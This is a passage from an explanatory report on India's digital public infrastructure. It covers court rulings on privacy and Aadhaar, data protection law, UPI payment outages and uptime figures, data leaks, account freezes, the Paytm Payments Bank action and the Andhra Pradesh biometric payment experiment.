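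All nine judges sided with Puttaswamy. They held that the constitution's guarantee of life and personal liberty protects privacy, as do other freedoms in the constitution, even though the text never mentions privacy. They left the ruling on Aadhaar itself to a bench of five judges.

### The proportionality test

Under Justice D. Y. Chandrachud's lead opinion, the state can still restrict privacy if it has a law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Justice Kaul added procedural guarantees against abuse, and later courts have applied both versions, according to the legal website Legalfly. Kaul's wording is close to a test that a lawyer in the case had proposed and Justice Nariman recorded in his opinion. The following year, the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018) divided proportionality into four stages of its own.

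Suppose a city wants to stop people from borrowing each other's bus passes and proposes to fingerprint every passenger. Putting the two judgments together, a court would ask:

1. Is there a law? An instruction from the transport department wouldn't be enough.
2. Is the goal legitimate? Preventing fare fraud is.
3. Does the measure help to achieve it? Fingerprints would catch most borrowed passes.
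4. Is there a less restrictive alternative that works equally well? The city could print a photo on each pass.
5. Is the harm out of proportion to the benefit? The city would recover some fares, but it might also end up with a record of everyone's journeys.
6. Are there safeguards? The court would want to know who can search the records and who checks on them.

The answer to the fourth question depends heavily on how strictly a judge reads "equally well". If photos catch only 95% of the fraud that fingerprints would, the city can argue that they don't work equally well. A judge who accepts this will let almost any intrusive measure through the fourth stage, so the fifth stage will mostly decide the case.

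### What the court did to Aadhaar

Parliament gave the Aadhaar project a statutory basis in 2016 by passing the Aadhaar Act. On 26 September 2018, a five-judge bench of India's Supreme Court upheld most of the Act by four to one.

| Use or rule | Majority's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare benefits (section 7) | Upheld | It has a statute and a legitimate aim, and the state collects little data |
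| Tax returns and tax numbers | Upheld | A separate statute requires the link, to stop people holding several tax numbers |
| Bank accounts | Struck down | It treats every customer as a suspected money launderer |
| SIM cards | Struck down | The order was only a government circular |
| School admission | Not allowed as a condition | Schooling is a child's right and not a welfare benefit |
| Private firms' checks by contract (section 57) | Struck down | A contract isn't a law |
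| Archiving of identity-check records for five years | Struck down | Six months is "more than sufficient" |
| Storing metadata about each check | Struck down as written | Authentication records should not include it |

Section 7 lets the government require Aadhaar for benefits it funds from its main account, the Consolidated Fund. The majority accepted that this makes enrolment compulsory in practice for anyone who needs those benefits. It saw a conflict between the right to privacy and the right to food and shelter, and thought that Aadhaar intruded little on privacy while helping to deliver food and shelter. But the government can't stretch "benefit" to cover whatever it likes. Section 7 doesn't apply to a retired official's pension, for example, because she earned it.

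The court reached different decisions on linking Aadhaar to tax and to bank accounts, though both involve money and fraud. It had already upheld the tax link in June 2017, with some qualifications, according to Legally India's *Overview of the Legal Issues around Aadhaar*. It rejected the bank rule, which required every customer to link an Aadhaar number or lose the use of the account, because the judges didn't think the government had justified imposing it on the whole population.

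Section 57 had allowed anyone to use Aadhaar to establish a person's identity "for any purpose", under a law or a contract. The majority kept the part about laws but warned that courts could review each such law. It struck down the part about contracts because such contracts would let companies exploit people's biometric data commercially.

The judges also limited how officials can obtain Aadhaar records. A court must now give the person a hearing before ordering disclosure. For national security, the Act had let a joint secretary, a fairly senior civil servant, order disclosure alone. The majority wanted a higher-ranking official to make that decision, preferably together with a judicial officer.

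On surveillance, the majority relied heavily on how little UIDAI learns. When someone scans a finger at a ration shop, UIDAI receives codes for the device and the organisation making the request, and answers yes or no. It doesn't learn the person's location or the reason for the check. The court called the system "purpose blind", which is a bit generous because the organisation's name can reveal the purpose. A request from a cancer hospital reveals a good deal about the patient, though UIDAI would know far more if it also kept the patient's medical notes.

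The majority's reasoning on exclusion was much less convincing. It accepted UIDAI's claim that biometric checks were 99.76% accurate, and reasoned that 99.76% of beneficiaries would suffer if the project ended. But people had collected rations with paper cards before Aadhaar and could have done so again. The accuracy figure also does not cover other steps, such as linking ration cards to Aadhaar, which caused most of the harm in Jharkhand. Even an error rate of 0.24% would mean about 65 million errors a year at the recent volume of 27 billion checks, if all of them used biometrics.

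The judges called exclusion "unproven", and Justice Ashok Bhushan, who wrote separately, saw no evidence that failures had increased since the Act. They did not have the results of the Jharkhand experiment, which came out only in 2020.

### Why one judge would have struck down the whole Act

Chandrachud, who had written the lead opinion on privacy the year before, dissented. He objected first that the government had introduced the Act as a money bill, a category meant for taxation and public spending, which the lower house can pass without the upper house's agreement. The majority accepted this because section 7 concerns spending and is the core of the Act. Chandrachud pointed to parts unrelated to spending, such as the section on private companies. He called the procedure a fraud on the constitution and held that it made the entire Act void.

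He would have reached the same result on privacy grounds. In his view, the government had not shown that less intrusive ways of identifying people would fail. He said that records of identity checks could be combined to build a profile of someone's life, and that UIDAI had no independent regulator. He also objected to making people's access to food depend on a technology known to fail sometimes. He would have given the government a year to pass a new law before it had to destroy the data.

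His argument about money bills later gained support. In November 2019, in *Rojer Mathew v. South Indian Bank*, another five-judge bench doubted the majority's reasoning and asked for a larger bench to consider it. But in January 2021 the court refused, again by four to one, to reconsider the Aadhaar judgment itself.

### How private companies got back in

Parliament amended the Aadhaar Act within a year. The 2019 amendment removed section 57, let individuals file complaints and gave children the right to leave the system when they turn 18. It raised the rank needed to order disclosure for national security to secretary, but did not require a judge's involvement, which the court had preferred but not ordered. It also let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar to verify customers again, provided the customer agreed and could use another document instead.

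On 31 January 2025 the government went further, with new rules that let a private company propose a use for Aadhaar checks and start once it has approval, as ThePrint's *Govt amends norms to restore Aadhaar verification process for private entities* (2025) reported. The permitted purposes include good governance, innovation and the spread of knowledge, and the check has to be voluntary, according to *Aadhaar Authentication Rules for Private Entities Notified by UIDAI* by PWOnlyIAS, an exam-coaching company. Almost any business could probably claim to be innovating. The law firm Khaitan & Co, in *Aadhaar authentication for private entities*, calls the approval criteria ambiguous and subjective.

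Prasanna S., a lawyer who has worked on challenges to the Act, told the technology site Gizbot that the government was trying to "re-legislate" section 57. He is right about the effect, though the legal basis has changed. The court objected mainly that a contract isn't a law, and these companies now rely on an Act, published rules and a government decision. Even so, the people they verify may not have a real choice. If a delivery company approves riders in a minute with Aadhaar but takes two weeks with a passport, a rider who needs to earn this week will use Aadhaar, and the company can truthfully record that he consented.

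### A data protection law with a large exit for the state

India passed its first general data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, in August 2023 and issued the accompanying rules in November 2025. The rules take effect in stages. Bar and Bench (2025) reported that the provisions for the Data Protection Board, which will investigate breaches and fine companies, came first, and that the main duties on notice and security begin 18 months later. Until 13 May 2027, most of the law can't be enforced against companies that misuse personal data.

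The Act gives the state broad exemptions. Under section 17(1), police and others investigating an offence are exempt from many duties but must still keep data secure. Section 17(2) lets the central government exempt a public body from the entire Act, on grounds such as state security and public order. The law firm ELP points out in *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) that such an exemption needs no time limit or safeguards. The exempt body doesn't have to tell people what it does with their data, and the Board can't hear their complaints.

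The government can also demand information from any company that holds personal data and, on security grounds, forbid the company to tell the person concerned. The Board can fine a company up to 2.5 billion rupees, but committees led by senior civil servants recommend the Board's members, according to the *Case Brief* from DSCI, an Indian data security industry body.

Several petitions now challenge India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. Venkatesh Nayak, a campaigner for access to government records, filed the first in February 2026. He argues that the Act's exemptions permit disproportionate surveillance and fail the safeguards part of the proportionality test, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's *SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026). That month, the Supreme Court refused to suspend the Act and referred the case to a larger bench, according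 to the Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026).

Most of the courtroom argument has been about a different section, which changes India's Right to Information Act. Officials could once release personal information if the public interest justified it, so a villager might obtain the list of people whom a ration dealer claimed to have served. The new wording exempts all "information which relates to personal information". The petitioners call this a "blanket ban", which may be too strong, since another clause still allows disclosure when the public interest outweighs the harm. They don't think this clause saves the amendment. Unlike the duties on companies, this change has been in force since November 2025.

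At a hearing on 7 August 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi asked whether the law could prohibit disclosure outright or had to take "a proportionate approach", Roy reported in *Can there be blanket ban on disclosure of personal information?* In October, 21 news publishers joined the challenge because the Act has no exemption for journalism. The court again declined to suspend the Act before hearing the government and set the next hearing for 17 November, Roy and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law*.

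Aadhaar is also before India's Supreme Court again. In June 2026 the court asked the government and the Election Commission to respond to a petition that would stop officials from accepting Aadhaar as proof of citizenship, address or date of birth (Roy, *Supreme Court seeks Centre, ECI response on plea*).

### People who can't blink for the camera

Opening a bank account from home in India usually involves a "liveness" check, in which the applicant looks into the phone's camera and often has to blink. The check stops fraudsters from holding up a photograph, but it also blocks Pragya Prasun, who survived an acid attack that damaged her face and eyes. She and other survivors went to the Supreme Court, which heard their case together with one brought by Amar Jain, a blind lawyer.

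On 30 April 2025, two judges held in *Pragya Prasun v. Union of India* that access to digital services is part of the right to life. They issued 20 directions to the government and regulators. Banks must offer customers ways other than blinking to show that they are live people, and paper applications must stay available. If a machine rejects an application, the applicant should be able to have a person review it. Specialists must regularly audit websites and apps for accessibility.

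In 2018 the majority treated failures as a minor drawback of a system that worked for nearly everyone. The 2025 judges instead started with the people it failed and told the state to accommodate them. They left the identity check in place and didn't overrule the Aadhaar judgment, which two judges had no power to do. But a ration-card holder with worn fingerprints could make much the same argument as a bank customer who can't blink.

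### Jamaica and Kenya

Jamaica's government planned a national identity system in 2017 under a law that would have made registration compulsory and refusal a crime. In April 2019, in *Robinson v. Attorney General*, three judges unanimously struck down the whole law. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes drew heavily on Justice Chandrachud's dissent in India's Aadhaar case. Differences in the law partly explain why the two courts reached different outcomes. Refusing to enrol in Aadhaar is not a crime, and Jamaica's constitution requires the government to show that a restriction on rights is demonstrably justified, which makes it harder to dismiss a risk as unproven. Jamaica passed a new law in 2021 that made enrolment voluntary.

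In January 2020, Kenya's High Court allowed a national biometric database if the government first put proper regulations in place, but barred the government from collecting DNA and location data. The government began issuing identity cards anyway. In October 2021, the court ruled this unlawful because nobody had carried out a data protection impact assessment, a study of privacy risks that Kenyan law requires before such a project begins. The court ordered the government to do one.

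A similar case would be harder to win in India. Rajkotwala and Jadhav note that Indian law requires such assessments only from organisations that the government has specially designated, however many people a system serves. Their example is Digi Yatra, which lets air travellers check in with their faces. The government maintained that passengers' data was stored on their phones and shared only with airports. But in 2024, after millions of people had used Digi Yatra, technical reporting alleged that the original app also sent some data to cloud servers associated with a private vendor.

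### An AI gateway that knows who is asking

Suppose the Indian government opens a public gateway to AI models. Anyone can use it for free after passing an Aadhaar check, and the gateway keeps every prompt, with the user's name, for six months. Asha asks it about a rash, then about a loan she can't repay, and then about how to leave her husband.

If a ministry imposed the identity check by circular, the court would quickly strike it down, as it did for SIM cards. A non-profit company like NPCI might instead impose the check through contracts with app makers. The court's objection to section 57 would apply to those contracts, although the company might argue that it isn't part of the state and so isn't bound by fundamental rights. The government could avoid both problems by passing a statute.

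The government's stated goal would then matter a great deal. If the goal were to ration a free service fairly, an identity check would help stop one person from taking many people's allowances, but anonymous digital tokens would work about as well. One office could check Asha's identity and issue her tokens, which the gateway could accept without learning whose they were. Cryptographers have known how to do this since the 1980s. The gateway also wouldn't need to keep the text of her questions to ration the service, so with this goal it should fail the fourth stage of the test.

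The government would have a stronger case if it said it wanted to trace people who use AI to commit crimes, because anonymous tokens can't do that. But it would need evidence that the records help catch serious criminals, and a careful criminal could avoid the gateway by running an open-weight model at home. The government would also be storing everyone's questions to find a few offenders, which is close to what the court objected to when the government wanted every bank account linked to Aadhaar.

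The gateway would also lose the defence that did most to save Aadhaar, which was that UIDAI didn't know why anyone was checking Sunita's identity. A monthly ration check produces six records of identity checks in six months. If Asha asks three questions a day, the gateway will have about 550 questions in her own words over the same period, many of them explaining exactly why she is asking. The court's six-month limit was for records of identity checks, and it would be a mistake to read it as permission to keep much more revealing records for just as long.

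A close case would probably depend on two more facts. The first is whether Asha could get what she needs some other way. If she can use a commercial chatbot instead, the government can argue that she chose the gateway. If the gateway is the only way to apply for crop insurance or reach a public health line, she has about as little choice as she had at the ration shop, and under *Pragya Prasun* the gateway would also need a route for people who can't pass the check.

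The second is who can read the prompts. A law that required a judge's order to read Asha's prompts, and required that she be told afterwards, would have a much better chance of being upheld than one that let the government exempt the gateway's operator under section 17(2). Under that exemption, she would have no right to know what the operator did with her questions and could not complain to the Board.

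On these facts, a court that closely followed the 2018 majority could well accept the identity check, especially for a subsidised service, and still order the gateway to stop storing prompts under people's names. A court that took Chandrachud's approach would probably reject both the check and the storage, unless the government could show that it had tried something less intrusive and that it hadn't worked.

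## How central switches and registers fail

Courts can restrict what the operator of a shared system does with people's data, but they can't keep the system running or prevent data theft. India's shared systems have broken down and leaked data, and the authorities have used their control over these systems to deny people access.

### The outages of spring 2025

On Saturday 12 April 2025, UPI payments began to fail across India at about 11:40 a.m. About half went through over the next two hours, and about 80% over the three hours after that, according to *UPI outage caused due to certain banks, says NPCI* (Gupta, 2025). The failures came from a routine query that banks send to the switch.

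When Asha pays Ravi and no confirmation arrives, the bank behind her app can send a "check transaction" request to find out what happened. That day, some banks were sending these requests repeatedly, even about old payments, without waiting for replies. A senior banker told Kawale and Panda (2025, *NPCI Issues 2 Circulars on API Usage*) that any slowdown made banks send more queries, which slowed the system further. If a bank asks every five seconds, a payment that takes a minute to clear generates 12 extra messages for the switch.

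NPCI first took some of its sites out of service, which helped only a little. It introduced a temporary fix at about 4:15 pm, and payments were back to normal by 4:40.

NPCI blamed the banks for flooding the switch with queries, but it had left them free to do so. NPCI's *Guideline on usage of UPI API’s* (2020) restricted the network's messages, including these queries, to approved purposes and threatened action against banks that broke the rule, but it didn't specify how many queries were too many. An industry participant quoted in Business Standard's *UPI outages* (2025) said that nobody enforced the existing limits because the network "works with trusted partners". Trust is a weak safeguard because a bank that floods the switch may only be trying to give its customers an answer.

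Later that month NPCI set specific rules, listed in IANS's *NPCI directs banks to limit ‘check transaction’ API usage*. A bank must wait 90 seconds before its first query about a payment and can send at most three, preferably within two hours. It can't send queries in bulk, and an approved auditor must review its systems every year. From August 2025, NPCI also limited customers to 50 balance checks a day in each app, according to Mondaq's *NPCI guidelines on UPI and API usage*.

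These limits address only one cause of outages. BOOM's *NPCI Rolls Out New Limits On UPI Balance Checks, Among Other Guidelines* (2025) attributes all four major outages between March and May 2025 to status queries, but the one on 26 March had a different cause. According to Rediff's *Tech Failures Behind UPI Outages* (2025), a telecom network fault disrupted payments for over an hour, and NPCI's chief executive later said it had replaced hardware. The cause of the 2 April outage is disputed. Business Standard's *UPI payments face outage for third time in a week* reports that NPCI pointed to falling success rates at some banks, while Rediff's sources blamed a fault in the software that manages network links.

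An AI gateway would need limits like these from its first day. Applications often resend a request automatically when a model is slow to answer, so a short delay at one popular model could quickly flood the gateway with repeated requests.

### What 99.72% counts

NPCI publishes a monthly uptime figure, the share of the month in which its UPI systems were working. It reports 100% for 65 of the 68 months from January 2020 to August 2025. The exceptions are January 2022, with 187 minutes of partial failure; March 2025, with 95 minutes; and April 2025. For April, NPCI lists 120 minutes at a 50% success rate and 180 minutes at 80%, which match the two stages of the outage on 12 April.

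The usual formula is:

uptime = 1 − (minutes of downtime ÷ minutes in the month)

NPCI's published uptime for April is 99.72%. April has 43,200 minutes, so this figure counts the first 120 minutes of downtime and leaves out the other 180.

| What counts as downtime on 12 April | Amount | Uptime for April |
|---|---|---|
| The two hours at 50% success | 120 minutes | 99.72% |
| All five hours | 300 minutes | 99.31% |
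| Each minute, weighted by the share of payments that failed | 96 minutes | 99.78% |
| Failed payments, as a share of the month's payments | About 64 million of 17.7 billion | 99.64% |

Weighting each minute by its failure rate gives a higher, more flattering figure than NPCI's method. The last row is a rough estimate, but it is probably closest to what customers experienced. It uses Rediff's figures of about 40 million payments in a disrupted hour and 590 million on an average day. The outage happened in the middle of the day, when people make more payments than at night. UPI has grown by about 40% since then, so the same five-hour outage would now affect around 90 million payments.

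More importantly, the uptime figure covers only NPCI's own systems. NPCI's *Declined (BD/TD) & Uptime* reports failures at banks separately, and counts an incident only if it lasts more than 30 minutes and causes more than 300,000 declined payments. A bank that handles five million payments a day gets about 208,000 in an average hour, so it could be down for a full hour without the incident being counted.

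On 7 August 2025, payments failed widely again. NPCI said a few banks had internal problems while its own systems were working normally, according to StartupTalky's *NPCI Blames Partner Bank Glitches for UPI Outage Affecting Millions*. NPCI's uptime for August was 100%. This may be accurate, but it is little use to a customer whose payment has failed at the till.

### Why a perfect switch would not be enough

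Asha's payment to Ravi needs five organisations to be working at once: her bank, his bank, the two banks that sponsor their apps, and NPCI. Engineers call such parts a series. If they fail independently, the availability of the whole is the product of the availabilities of the parts:

A = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ

If each of the five organisations works 99.9% of the time, the payment works 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%, of the time. Each organisation is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, but Asha can't pay Ravi for a total of about three and a half hours. Making the switch perfect would raise the payment's availability only to 99.6%.

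Most of the trouble reported in 2026 came from banks. On 1 April, the first day of the financial year, payments stalled for hours at several large banks, and early checks pointed to the banks' own servers, according to Gizbot's *UPI Transaction Failed* (2026). IANS's *UPI outage* reported that State Bank of India had extended its planned maintenance until 12:30 pm. The same bank had struggled around the same date a year earlier, according to Kawale's *UPI outage hits transactions as year-end rush strains bank servers*. On 6 September 2026, it had trouble again, with both UPI and the older IMPS service down intermittently, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *SBI Service Down* (2026).

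A failure at the switch is still worse than one at a bank because it affects everyone at once. If State Bank goes down, Asha can pay from an account at another bank. Srikanth Lakshmanan of the Cashless Consumer project, quoted in Angel One's *UPI Outages Explained*, calls NPCI a single point of failure because no bank can receive a customer's PIN without it.

A second way to pay helps a great deal, provided it doesn't fail along with the first. For two independent routes with availabilities a and b, the chance that at least one works is:

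A = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose UPI works 99.5% of the time and Asha has enough cash on her 95% of the time. With both, she can pay 1 − 0.005 × 0.05, or 99.975%, of the time. Carrying cash cuts the time she can't pay from three and a half hours a month to about 11 minutes, even though cash is less reliable than UPI.

Cash is a reliable backup for digital payments only if people already have it on hand. On 30 November 2026, a server problem disrupted UPI and cash machines at the same time in the southern city of Mysuru, and people without cash could neither pay by phone nor withdraw money, according to Star of Mysore's *Server glitch hits UPI transactions* (2026). The two services looked separate but seem to have shared a component. If both need the same bank's computers, and those work 99.9% of the time, adding more payment routes through that bank cannot raise availability above 99.9%.

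UPI Lite lets customers move a small sum from their bank into a wallet in the app and spend it without a PIN (Hindustan Times, *SBI UPI services to remain unavailable for 45 minutes tomorrow*, 2026). State Bank recommends it during planned maintenance (Lokmat Times, *UPI Down*, 2026). The standard version still sends payments through NPCI, so it protects against a failed bank but not a failed switch. A variant called UPI Lite X lets two phones held close together exchange money without a network connection. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a small open-weight model stored on the user's device, which would give worse answers but keep working during an outage.

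Private networks break down too. In June 2018, a piece of equipment in one of Visa's European data centres partly failed, and the backup didn't take over properly. Visa told a British parliamentary committee that 5.2 million of 51.2 million transactions failed over about ten hours. That is about one in ten, compared with about one in three during UPI's five hours of disruption. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud data centres in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, Signal, Venmo and many other services for much of a day.

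These cases give little reason to think that public operators are less reliable than private ones. The cases differ in how much of a country depends on one operator. A British shopper whose Visa card failed in 2018 could try a Mastercard, which ran on another company's network. Indians rely on UPI so heavily that when it fails, many have no other digital payment method they are used to.

### Leaks from the core and thefts at the edge

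In January 2018, Rachna Khaira, a reporter for the Indian newspaper The Tribune, paid 500 rupees to a seller she found through WhatsApp. Within minutes she had a username and password for a website where she could enter any Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph, phone number and email address. For another 300 rupees, she got software to print a copy of anyone's Aadhaar card.

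UIDAI denied a breach. It said someone had misused a search tool meant for officials who handle complaints, and that fingerprints and iris scans were safe. It also filed a police complaint that named Khaira, which drew wide criticism. A week later, it announced temporary 16-digit numbers that people could give out in place of their Aadhaar number.

UIDAI was right that nobody had broken into the central database. The seller was offering access that UIDAI had designed for somebody else. But that makes little difference to a person whose address is for sale. The central design also made the leak far more serious, because a login stolen from one office could open the records of more than a billion people instead of the few thousand it served.

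In 2025, thieves attacked Brazil's payment system, Pix, through a company called C&M Software, again without attacking the system's centre. Small Brazilian banks often connect to Pix through technology companies like C&M, much as Asha's app connects to UPI through Axis Bank. According to the police, a C&M employee sold his login to criminals and later ran commands for them, for a total of 15,000 reais (about $2,700).

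On 30 June 2025, the criminals used this access to send payment orders in the names of C&M's clients. The orders had valid credentials, so the central bank's system executed them. The money came from reserves the clients kept at the central bank to settle payments, not from customers' accounts. BMP, which provides banking services to other firms, lost about 541 million reais, roughly 36,000 times what the criminals had paid the employee.

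The attackers did not compromise the central bank's own systems, and the bank cut off C&M's access while it investigated. Two months later, thieves struck again through another connecting company, Sinqia. In September, the central bank limited transfers by institutions that connect through such companies to 15,000 reais each. The limit makes a stolen password much less valuable, though it doesn't stop anyone from selling one. A thief would now have to send more than 36,000 transfers to take 541 million reais, and somebody would probably notice that many.

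A breach of the central switch and a breach at a connected firm require different defences. Limits on each participant contain the damage when one of hundreds of firms has poor security, but they do nothing if someone takes over the switch, which can see or alter everyone's messages. The best protection against that is for the switch to store as little as possible. If an AI gateway kept no prompts, an intruder could read what passed through during the break-in but not earlier prompts.

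### Frozen accounts

The authorities can also use a payment network to block people deliberately. In 2024 a roadside food seller found that his bank had frozen his account after the police traced 105 rupees from an online fraud to it. In *Pawan Kumar Rai v. Union of India*, the Delhi High Court ordered the bank to reopen the account and hold back only the 105 rupees.

His case shows a drawback of the records that help small traders borrow. When a fraudster buys lunch by UPI, investigators can follow the money through each account to the stall and ask every bank along the way to hold it, which they could not do if he paid cash. This is very useful for recovering stolen savings, since thieves move money within minutes. But the seller cannot know where a customer's 105 rupees came from.

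Indian police can freeze a bank account without first getting a judge's permission. Section 106 of the criminal procedure code that took effect in July 2024, like section 102 of the code it replaced, lets an officer seize property that may be connected with a crime. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that this includes bank accounts. The officer has to report the seizure to a magistrate, and the account holder can ask the magistrate to lift it or petition a High Court. Either route takes time and usually requires a lawyer, and the police force that ordered the freeze may be in a distant state.

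In 2023 the Kerala High Court heard a group of such cases, *Dr. Sajeer v. Reserve Bank of India*. The court told the banks to freeze only the sums that the police had named, and gave the police up to eight months to say whether they still needed the freeze. A trader with little saved can manage with 105 rupees frozen, but may have to close the business if the bank freezes the whole account.

### How the RBI cut off Paytm's bank

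The most prominent company to lose its place in the system is Paytm Payments Bank, an affiliate of the third-largest UPI app. The RBI acted in stages:

- In March 2022, it barred the bank from taking new customers and ordered an audit of its computer systems.
- In January 2024, it ordered the bank to stop taking deposits. RBI's *Action against Paytm Payments Bank Ltd under Section 35A* (2024) cites "persistent non-compliances" that outside auditors had found.
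- In February 2024, the RBI gave customers and merchants more time to make other arrangements, until 15 March.
- On 24 April 2026, the RBI (2026) cancelled the bank's licence, with effect from the same day.
- In July 2026, the Delhi High Court ordered the bank's closure and appointed a liquidator, according to The Pioneer's *Delhi High Court ordered winding up of Paytm Payments Bank, says RBI* (2026).

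Only the last step, winding up Paytm Payments Bank, needed a court order, which the Delhi High Court granted on the RBI's petition (Thyagarajan, *Delhi High Court orders winding up of Paytm Payments Bank*).

| Action | Who decides | Judge's approval needed first? | Where to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing a customer's account | Police | No | A magistrate or a High Court |
| Restricting a bank's business | RBI | No | The RBI itself or a High Court |
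| Cancelling a bank's licence | RBI | No | The central government, within 30 days, or a High Court |
| Closing the bank for good | High Court | Yes | A higher court |

The bank had far more warning than the chickpea seller, with more than four years between the first restriction and the closure order. But the public notice of April 2026 doesn't describe what the bank did. It mostly repeats the wording of the banking law, saying, for example, that the management's character was "prejudicial to the interest of depositors". The notice also says that the bank had enough money to repay every depositor, so the RBI wasn't rescuing customers from a collapse. A regulator may have good reasons to keep an audit report private, but outsiders then can't judge whether the penalty was fair.

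Paytm's customers could keep using its app because UPI separates the app from the bank. In March 2024, NPCI let Paytm continue as an ordinary payment app, with four other banks as sponsors to take over the work of the one the RBI had removed. Paytm said in August 2026 that its app and UPI payments were working normally, according to Webindia123's *Paytm App and Paytm UPI payments working normally* (2026).

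Private companies block customers too, often with less explanation. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. No Indian court or regulator had asked Microsoft to do this. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. By then, Nayara had moved its email to an Indian provider. A bank that NPCI removed from UPI could also sue, but it would have no substitute for UPI while it waited.

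## What the state must be able to do

For a shared digital system, state capacity means the ability to write a clear specification, run the system or supervise the company that does, correct errors, and answer complaints. This capacity is much harder to copy than software. When a bank floods the payment switch with requests or freezes the wrong account, for example, someone has to notice, find the cause and fix it.

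### The Andhra Pradesh experiment

Jharkhand's fingerprint checks cut many people off from their rations. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports much better results from a similar check that the southern state of Andhra Pradesh had introduced a few years earlier.

The state issued smartcards for two schemes. One was the national employment scheme, which then guaranteed every rural household 100 days of paid work a year. The other paid small pensions to groups such as old people, widows and disabled people. Before the smartcards, an official called a field assistant recorded who had worked, and the wages went to post office accounts. Many workers left their passbooks with him, and he collected the cash for them. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, the field assistant might report 150, give her 90 and keep the other 60.

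Lakshmi uses a smartcard to collect her wages in the village from a local woman who works for the bank's contractor. She puts the card into a handheld reader, which scans one of her ten fingers, chosen at random, and compares it with the print stored on the card. If they match, she gets her cash and a printed receipt. The reader doesn't need to connect to a central database, so a weak phone signal can't make the check fail.

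The state had assigned each district to a single bank. By late 2009 the banks in eight of the 23 districts, with a rural population of about 19 million, had made very little progress, so the state gave those districts to banks that had done better elsewhere. It also let the researchers decide by lottery which of 296 sub-districts would get the cards first. The researchers compared the 112 that went first with the 45 that waited more than two years, and left out the 139 in between. In 2012 the researchers sampled ten households in each of 880 villages and compared what people said they had received with the official payment records.

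| Outcome | Areas still waiting | Effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collect a wage payment | Almost two hours | 22 minutes less |
| Delay between work and pay | 34 days | 6 to 10 days less |
| Households that had worked on the scheme | 42% | 7.1 points more |
| Leakage of wages | 30.8% | 12.7 points less |
| Leakage of pensions | About 6% | 2.8 points less |

Households' earnings from the employment scheme rose by 24%, while government spending on it didn't change. The extra money must have come from what officials used to take. Before the reform, they often claimed wages in the names of real people who had neither worked nor been paid. Once those people had cards, officials seem to have found it easier to give them real work.

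The size of the fall in leakage is less certain than its direction. Many households held more than one job card, so the researchers had to estimate how much official pay belonged to each household. The working paper, *Building State Capacity* (2014), put the fall at 10.8 points, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. The simpler comparison of reported earnings with official payments didn't need that adjustment and showed a clear improvement. Surprise visits to worksites found about 36% more people at work in the areas with cards, which suggests that workers weren't exaggerating their earnings to protect officials, though this result was also imprecise.

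The fingerprints explain only part of the improvement. Payments became faster for everyone in the villages that switched, including people without cards, probably because the cash now came to the village, but leakage fell only among people with cards. This part of the analysis wasn't randomised, but it suggests that a state could have delivered the faster payments without checking fingerprints.

The new system was cheap. The banks earned a 2% commission in villages that had switched, which were about two-thirds of the total, and wages in the eight districts came to $303 million a year:

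303 × ⅔ × 0.02 ≈ $4 million

The estimated fall in wage leakage was worth $38.5 million a year. This money went to the workers, so the government saved none of it. About 90% of the workers who had used the new system preferred it to the old one.

### Why the two states got different results

Andhra Pradesh never made the cards compulsory. It had tested them for four years in other districts, and a village switched only after at least 40% of the people on a scheme had enrolled. People without a card could still collect their money by signing a paper register, and those whose fingerprints failed had a manual alternative. After two years, only about half of payments in the reform areas went to people with cards. Jharkhand, by contrast, had machines in more than 90% of its ration shops within six months, and it made the identity check compulsory before many households had linked their ration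 cards to Aadhaar.

Andhra Pradesh's leniency let officials go on claiming wages for workers who didn't exist, and the experiment found no clear fall in that kind of fraud. The researchers suspect that this loophole also protected honest people who couldn't get a card. That is plausible, but the states differed in many other ways, and the experiment didn't test a compulsory version.

In their later review of both reforms, Muralidharan and colleagues argue that the states' priorities mattered more than their capacity. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve the service, while Jharkhand wanted to save money. Andhra Pradesh ranked third of 19 states on an index of governance and Jharkhand 17th, yet Jharkhand carried out its reform faster. They are right about priorities, but speed is a low standard for judging capacity. Jharkhand could install machines quickly, but it couldn't tell who had stopped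 getting food or give those people a reliable way around the check.

Both governments also misread complaints. Andhra Pradesh nearly scrapped its cards in 2013 because senior officials kept hearing about problems, often from local officials who had lost income. The survey showing how many workers liked the cards helped to save them. In Jharkhand, activists reported that real people were going without food, but many officials assumed the activists were exaggerating. A government that only counts complaints can end a programme that people like or dismiss reports of real harm.

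### Who runs the systems, and who can question them

| | NPCI | UIDAI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-profit company | Authority set up under the Aadhaar Act |
| Who controls it | 65 banks and payment firms own it, with state-owned banks in the majority | The central government appoints its leaders |
| Supervisor | Reserve Bank of India | Ministry of Electronics and IT |
| Auditor | A firm that the national auditor appoints | The national auditor |
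| Must answer information requests? | No, under a 2019 ruling | Yes, with exceptions |

NPCI began as an initiative of the Reserve Bank and the Indian Banks' Association, according to its *PFMI Disclosure Report* (2023), one of its self-assessments against international principles for payment systems. The report says NPCI typically has no contract with the people who use its services. Asha's contracts are with her bank and her app, so if the switch loses her payment, she has to complain to them.

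India's Right to Information Act lets people demand records from public authorities. In 2019 the Central Information Commission, which hears appeals under the Act, decided that NPCI wasn't a public authority. The government held no shares in it directly, appointed none of its directors and didn't control its daily work. State-owned banks held 57% of the shares at the time, according to The Quint's *NPCI A Public Body?*, but the commission treated those banks as separate from the government.

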